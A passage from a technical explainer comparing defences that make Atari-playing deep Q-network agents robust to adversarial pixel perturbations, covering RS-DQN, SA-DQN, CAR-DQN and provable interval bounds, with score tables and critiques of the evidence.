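1. The student picks a move, and the program stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. The program draws a batch of transitions and updates the Q-network in the ordinary way, with targets from the Q-network's own lagging copy.
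3. For a sampled frame s, it computes an attacked version s̃ that makes the student less likely to choose the action it prefers on s.
4. It trains the student to choose, on s̃, the action that the Q-network prefers on s.

The loss in step 4 is

L = −log π_S(a* | s̃) + ( V_S(s̃) − V_Q(s) )², with a* = argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

Here π_S is the softmax of the student's outputs. The first term is 0.92 if the student gives the Q-network's action a probability of 0.4 on the attacked frame, and 0.11 if that probability is 0.9. Both networks also have a separate output V for the value of the frame as a whole, so the second term pulls the student's value for the attacked frame towards the Q-network's value for the clean one.

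Training one network to copy another's choices is called policy distillation. Researchers had mostly used it to compress an already trained network, whereas in RS-DQN the two networks learn together. Copying alone gives no protection, so the protection has to come from copying on attacked frames.

The student's mistakes cannot enter the targets, because the Q-network computes those by itself. They can still affect which transitions reach the buffer, but Q-learning can use data from another policy as long as that policy explores enough. The Q-network never plays, like the passive learner that did badly in the experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues, but here the student keeps copying it. If the Q-network overrates an action, the student will soon try that action, and the new data can correct the estimate.

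Fischer and colleagues trained agents on five games for 4 million frames, using a one-step attack with ε = 0.004 in step 3. They tested the agents with PGD at the same ε. The table gives averages over 15 games, with the standard deviation between games for RS-DQN.

| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, 4 steps | RS-DQN, clean | RS-DQN, 4 steps | RS-DQN, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 ± 1.0 | 27.9 ± 1.2 | 28.1 ± 1.8 |
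| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 ± 2.9 | 15.9 ± 2.3 | 16.8 ± 3.5 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 ± 7.0 | 70.3 ± 21.7 | 66.9 ± 26.5 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 3 | 113 ± 165 | 121 ± 172 | 160 ± 198 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 ± 16,799 | 9,293 ± 12,067 | 7,660 ± 10,213 |

RS-DQN's clean score was about 4 points lower on Pong and Freeway, but attacks barely reduced it further. On Boxing, it lost about a quarter of its score but still won easily.

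The Bank Heist and Road Runner figures are much less precise, because their standard deviations are larger than their averages. RS-DQN's Bank Heist average even rises as the attack gets stronger, which must be due to chance. Its clean average there is half that of the ordinary DQN, but 15 games are too few to establish a difference of that size. The way the agents were chosen adds more noise, because the researchers played only one validation game every ten training episodes and kept the weights with the highest score. A single lucky game could therefore determine which agent they tested. Still, RS-DQN could score under attack in both games, while the ordinary DQN scored zero in all 15 attacked games of Road Runner.

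In Pong, RS-DQN trained against one-step FGSM, as the early agents did, yet it held its score against 50-step PGD. A weak training attack therefore can't be the whole reason the early agents failed against stronger ones. The PGD test is somewhat weak because it starts from the clean frame and takes very small steps, but it still reduced the ordinary DQN's score to −21.

In a second run, the researchers perturbed the observations throughout training with their reinforcing attack, which strengthens the preferred action. The plain DQN trained this way had scored −12.9 on Pong under four-step PGD, while RS-DQN scored 18.1.

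### The cost of a proof

A better attack might still succeed against an agent that scores well under PGD. Fischer and colleagues therefore trained another version of RS-DQN whose choices they could prove to be stable. The program passes a range of frames through the student instead of a single attacked frame. Each pixel becomes an interval from ε below its true value to ε above it, and each layer computes output intervals that are guaranteed to contain every possible result. If the lowest possible output for the preferred action is above the highest possible output for every other action, no attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can change the chosen action.

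Such intervals are usually wider than necessary. In the invented four-input network used earlier to illustrate FGSM, "up" is worth 2.00 and "down" 1.90, and each action's absolute weights add up to 5. At ε = 0.0125, the interval for "up" runs from 1.9375 to 2.0625 and the one for "down" from 1.8375 to 1.9625. They overlap, so the proof fails. But no single input both minimizes "up" and maximizes "down", and the true margin never falls below 0.025. The proof works only for ε below 0.01, although no attack succeeds until about 0.017. A network trained on these intervals has to become less sensitive to its input than real attacks require, which may reduce its skill.

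Training shifted gradually from ordinary copying to the interval loss between frame 500,000 and the end, while ε rose from 0 to 1/255. The last column shows the largest change per pixel, in brightness steps out of 255, for which the student's move was provably stable on average.

| Game | DQN, clean | Provable RS-DQN, clean | Provable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
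| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

For the ordinary DQN, the provable change was at most 0.001 of a step. On Freeway and Boxing, an agent could learn both to play well and to be provably stable. On Pong, the provable agent's average score was 15 points lower. The standard deviation between games was 14, so the agent must have won some games clearly and lost others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the provable agents, because the researchers tested those agents with their final weights but took the ordinary DQN from its best validation game.

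### A penalty on a single network

State-adversarial DQN (SA-DQN), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, adds the consistency penalty described earlier to the ordinary DQN loss and needs no second network. The penalty discourages the network from changing its preferred action on an attacked frame. In the invented network, "down" led "up" by 1.96 to 1.94 after the FGSM attack, so the penalty on that frame would be 0.02.

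The penalty acts on the same weights that produce the values, so it could distort the targets indirectly. The researchers kept its coefficient small, between 0.005 and 0.02, and left the penalty out at the start of training.

The penalty has two versions. One uses PGD to search for the worst attacked frame, and may miss it. The other computes an upper bound on how far any other action's Q-value could exceed the chosen action's, using a method that gives tighter bounds than plain intervals. Training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 with the search and 50 with the bound. The table gives averages over 50 episodes at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

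| Game | Search version, clean | Search version, 10-step PGD | Bound version, clean | Bound version, 10-step PGD | Moves proved stable (bound version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

In the same test, the group's DQN trained with half of its frames under attack scored at or near the minimum in all four games. Extending PGD to 50 steps did not lower the bound version's scores any further. These large differences come from one study, on the same games and at the same budget, and are the best evidence that moving the attack out of value learning fixes the early method.

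The 2020 paper also presents SA-DQN as better than RS-DQN on most games, but its figures are not enough to show this. The RS-DQN scores it quotes, such as 19.7 on clean Pong and 18.1 under attack, come from the agents that trained under the reinforcing attack. Those agents had trained for 4 million frames instead of 6 million, and they faced four-step PGD instead of ten-step, a difference the paper acknowledges. The two groups' ordinary agents also scored very differently. On BankHeist, the ordinary DQN scored 1,308 in one study and 222 in the other, so most of the gap between the defended agents is probably not due to the defence. The search version of SA-DQN and the quoted RS-DQN agent both kept about four fifths of their clean BankHeist score under attack.

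### Several changes at once

Both methods change more than the frames that the value estimate learns from. RS-DQN also adds a network, replaces a value error with a loss on actions, and has the student explore, with four times the usual NoisyNet noise on its weights while it plays. The published results don't include a student that copied on clean frames only, or a Q-network trained directly on the same attacked frames with the same program. Fischer and colleagues say that training the Q-network directly with adversarial examples severely hurts its performance, but they cite earlier papers for this and did not run the comparison.

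SA-DQN keeps the single network and the usual random exploration, so neither a second network nor new exploration is essential. It still differs from the early recipe in several ways. CAR-DQN, which fits a clean target on the worst frame within the budget, further narrows down which differences matter.

| Method | Frames used to choose moves | Frames used for targets | Loss on attacked frames |
|---|---|---|---|
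| Early DQN retraining (stored perturbation) | Clean and attacked | Clean and attacked | Error in the value |
| RS-DQN | Clean | Clean | Copying the Q-network |
| SA-DQN | Clean | Clean | Penalty for a changed preference |
| CAR-DQN | Clean | Clean | Error in the value |

CAR-DQN trains its values on perturbed frames and still plays well, so perturbed inputs are not harmful if the target comes from a clean frame. The early agents' problems probably came mainly from computing targets on perturbed frames, choosing actions from perturbed frames, or training on old perturbations. Those agents trained on perturbations that had been in the buffer for a long time, whereas all three later methods compute each perturbation against the current weights when they draw the batch.

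The training schedule is a less likely cause. SA-DQN and CAR-DQN both raised the perturbation budget gradually, starting from an agent that had already learned something. The adversarially trained RS-DQN used a fixed budget, with no gradual increase described, and learned all five games. A slow start may help, but it doesn't seem necessary when the values come from clean frames.

Clean targets alone do not make an agent robust. In the small environments of Venkatesh and colleagues, agents that chose their moves under attack but learned from clean targets were about as easy to fool as ordinary ones. Most likely, clean value learning lets the agent learn the game, while the extra loss on attacked frames makes its moves stable. One could test this by starting from a single trained DQN, with one attack and one schedule, and switching attacked frames on or off separately for the moves, the targets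 and the inputs to the loss. That experiment, which none of these studies ran, would need eight kinds of agent, each trained several times.

### The clean action as a label

Both repairs give the learner the action that the network prefers on the clean frame as a label, which stays the same when the image changes. Ordinary Q-learning has no such label. The label can be wrong in two ways.

The network may rank the wrong action highest even on the clean frame, as it usually does early in training. RS-DQN handles this fairly well because its Q-network keeps learning from rewards regardless of what the student has learned, and the student's labels improve as the Q-network's ranking improves. In SA-DQN, an early penalty could make a wrong ranking harder to correct, which is a good reason to leave the penalty out at first.

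The clean action may also be the wrong response to an attack, as it was for the robot on the cliff path. This does no harm if the training succeeds completely, because an agent that never misreads its position can take the short path safely. If the training succeeds only partly, the agent is in danger because it follows a plan that assumes perfect play but is still sometimes fooled. On Atari, with perturbations of one brightness step, the high scores under attack suggest that the clean action is nearly always still good, but this is less certain when larger perturbations are allowed.

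### Larger budgets and learned attackers

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) divides current defences into two families. Regularization-based methods, such as SA-DQN, add a term to the loss. Attack-driven methods train the agent on play recorded under attack, as the early studies did. Attack-driven methods are still used, but their attackers now learn by reinforcement learning, usually against agents without a replay buffer, such as PPO agents. This is consistent with the view that a replay buffer makes the early method harder to use.

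In 2025, Li and colleagues retested SA-DQN on Atari alongside CAR-DQN and two other regularization-based methods, RADIAL and WocaR. RADIAL adds a loss built from bounds on the network's outputs, and WocaR also learns an estimate of the agent's value under the worst attack. All the agents had trained at a budget of 1/255, and the bound versions of all four methods kept nearly their full clean scores at that budget. The next table gives the results at 5/255. Each cell is the lower of two average scores, one under ten-step PGD and one under MinBest, an attack the paper credits to Huang and colleagues.

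| Method (bound version) | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | −19.6 | 27.7 | 1,030 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL | 4.9 | 29.0 | 733 | 23,248 |
| WocaR | 20.6 | 29.0 | 1,041 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 21.0 | 27.6 | 1,191 | 15,592 |

SA-DQN collapsed on Pong and RoadRunner, consistent with the Pong failure that Tekgul and colleagues had found at ε = 0.02. Its successors did better on both games, though every method lost about half or more of its RoadRunner score. The search version of SA-DQN was even more fragile and had already fallen to −19.4 on Pong and zero on RoadRunner at 3/255. Fitting clean targets on attacked inputs helped there too, since the search version of CAR-DQN scored at least 16.8 on Pong and 25,740 on RoadRunner in the same tests.

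RADIAL's Pong agent scored a perfect 21.0 under ten-step PGD at 5/255 but only 4.9 under MinBest. PGD missed perturbations that MinBest found, even though PGD is often treated as the stronger attack, so a high score under PGD alone may not show that an agent is robust.

A trained attacker could find more weaknesses than PGD. PGD looks for any change of action on the current frame, while a trained attacker can choose the changes that do the most damage later in the game. Trained attackers originally struggled with inputs as large as an Atari screen. PA-AD (2022) solved this by training only the part that picks which wrong action to aim for, and using an ordinary gradient calculation to find the pixels that produce it. Nakanishi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that defences based on smoothness, including the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, had not been robust enough against stronger attacks.

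The clearest figures for this come from tests by Li and colleagues on simulated robots. On Walker2d, a PPO agent trained with the penalty scored 4,875 without an attack, 2,775 under the robust Sarsa attack and 997 under PA-AD. An ordinary PPO agent scored 336 under PA-AD, so the penalty helped, but the agent trained with it still lost most of its score. The PPO counterpart of CAR-DQN scored 4,303 under the same attack.

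There is less evidence about the Atari agents, which the 2025 retest attacked only with PGD and MinBest. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested defended agents on Pong with PA-AD and a newer attack. The newer attack cut a DQN's score to 2.97 and an A3C agent's to 3.54. But the defence that failed, MF, is neither a consistency penalty nor a student network, so the result is only weak evidence about SA-DQN or RS-DQN. Li and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Korkmaz, which found that agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL remained vulnerable to perturbation directions that do not depend on the policy.

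If the bound proves that a move is stable, a learned attacker cannot change it either, so there is no need to test that move with an attack. At 1/255 this covers every move that the bound version of SA-DQN made in the test games of Pong and Freeway, and about 99% of its moves on BankHeist. On RoadRunner the 2020 study proved 47.5% of the moves stable and the 2025 retest 82%, which leaves many frames that a learned attacker could exploit. Checking those frames exhaustively is impractical, because even 20 unproved frames with two possible moves each would require playing out about a million versions of the game. For the search versions of SA-DQN and CAR-DQN, the retest proved no moves stable except a quarter of SA-DQN's on Freeway, so their scores are only as reliable as the attacks researchers have tried.
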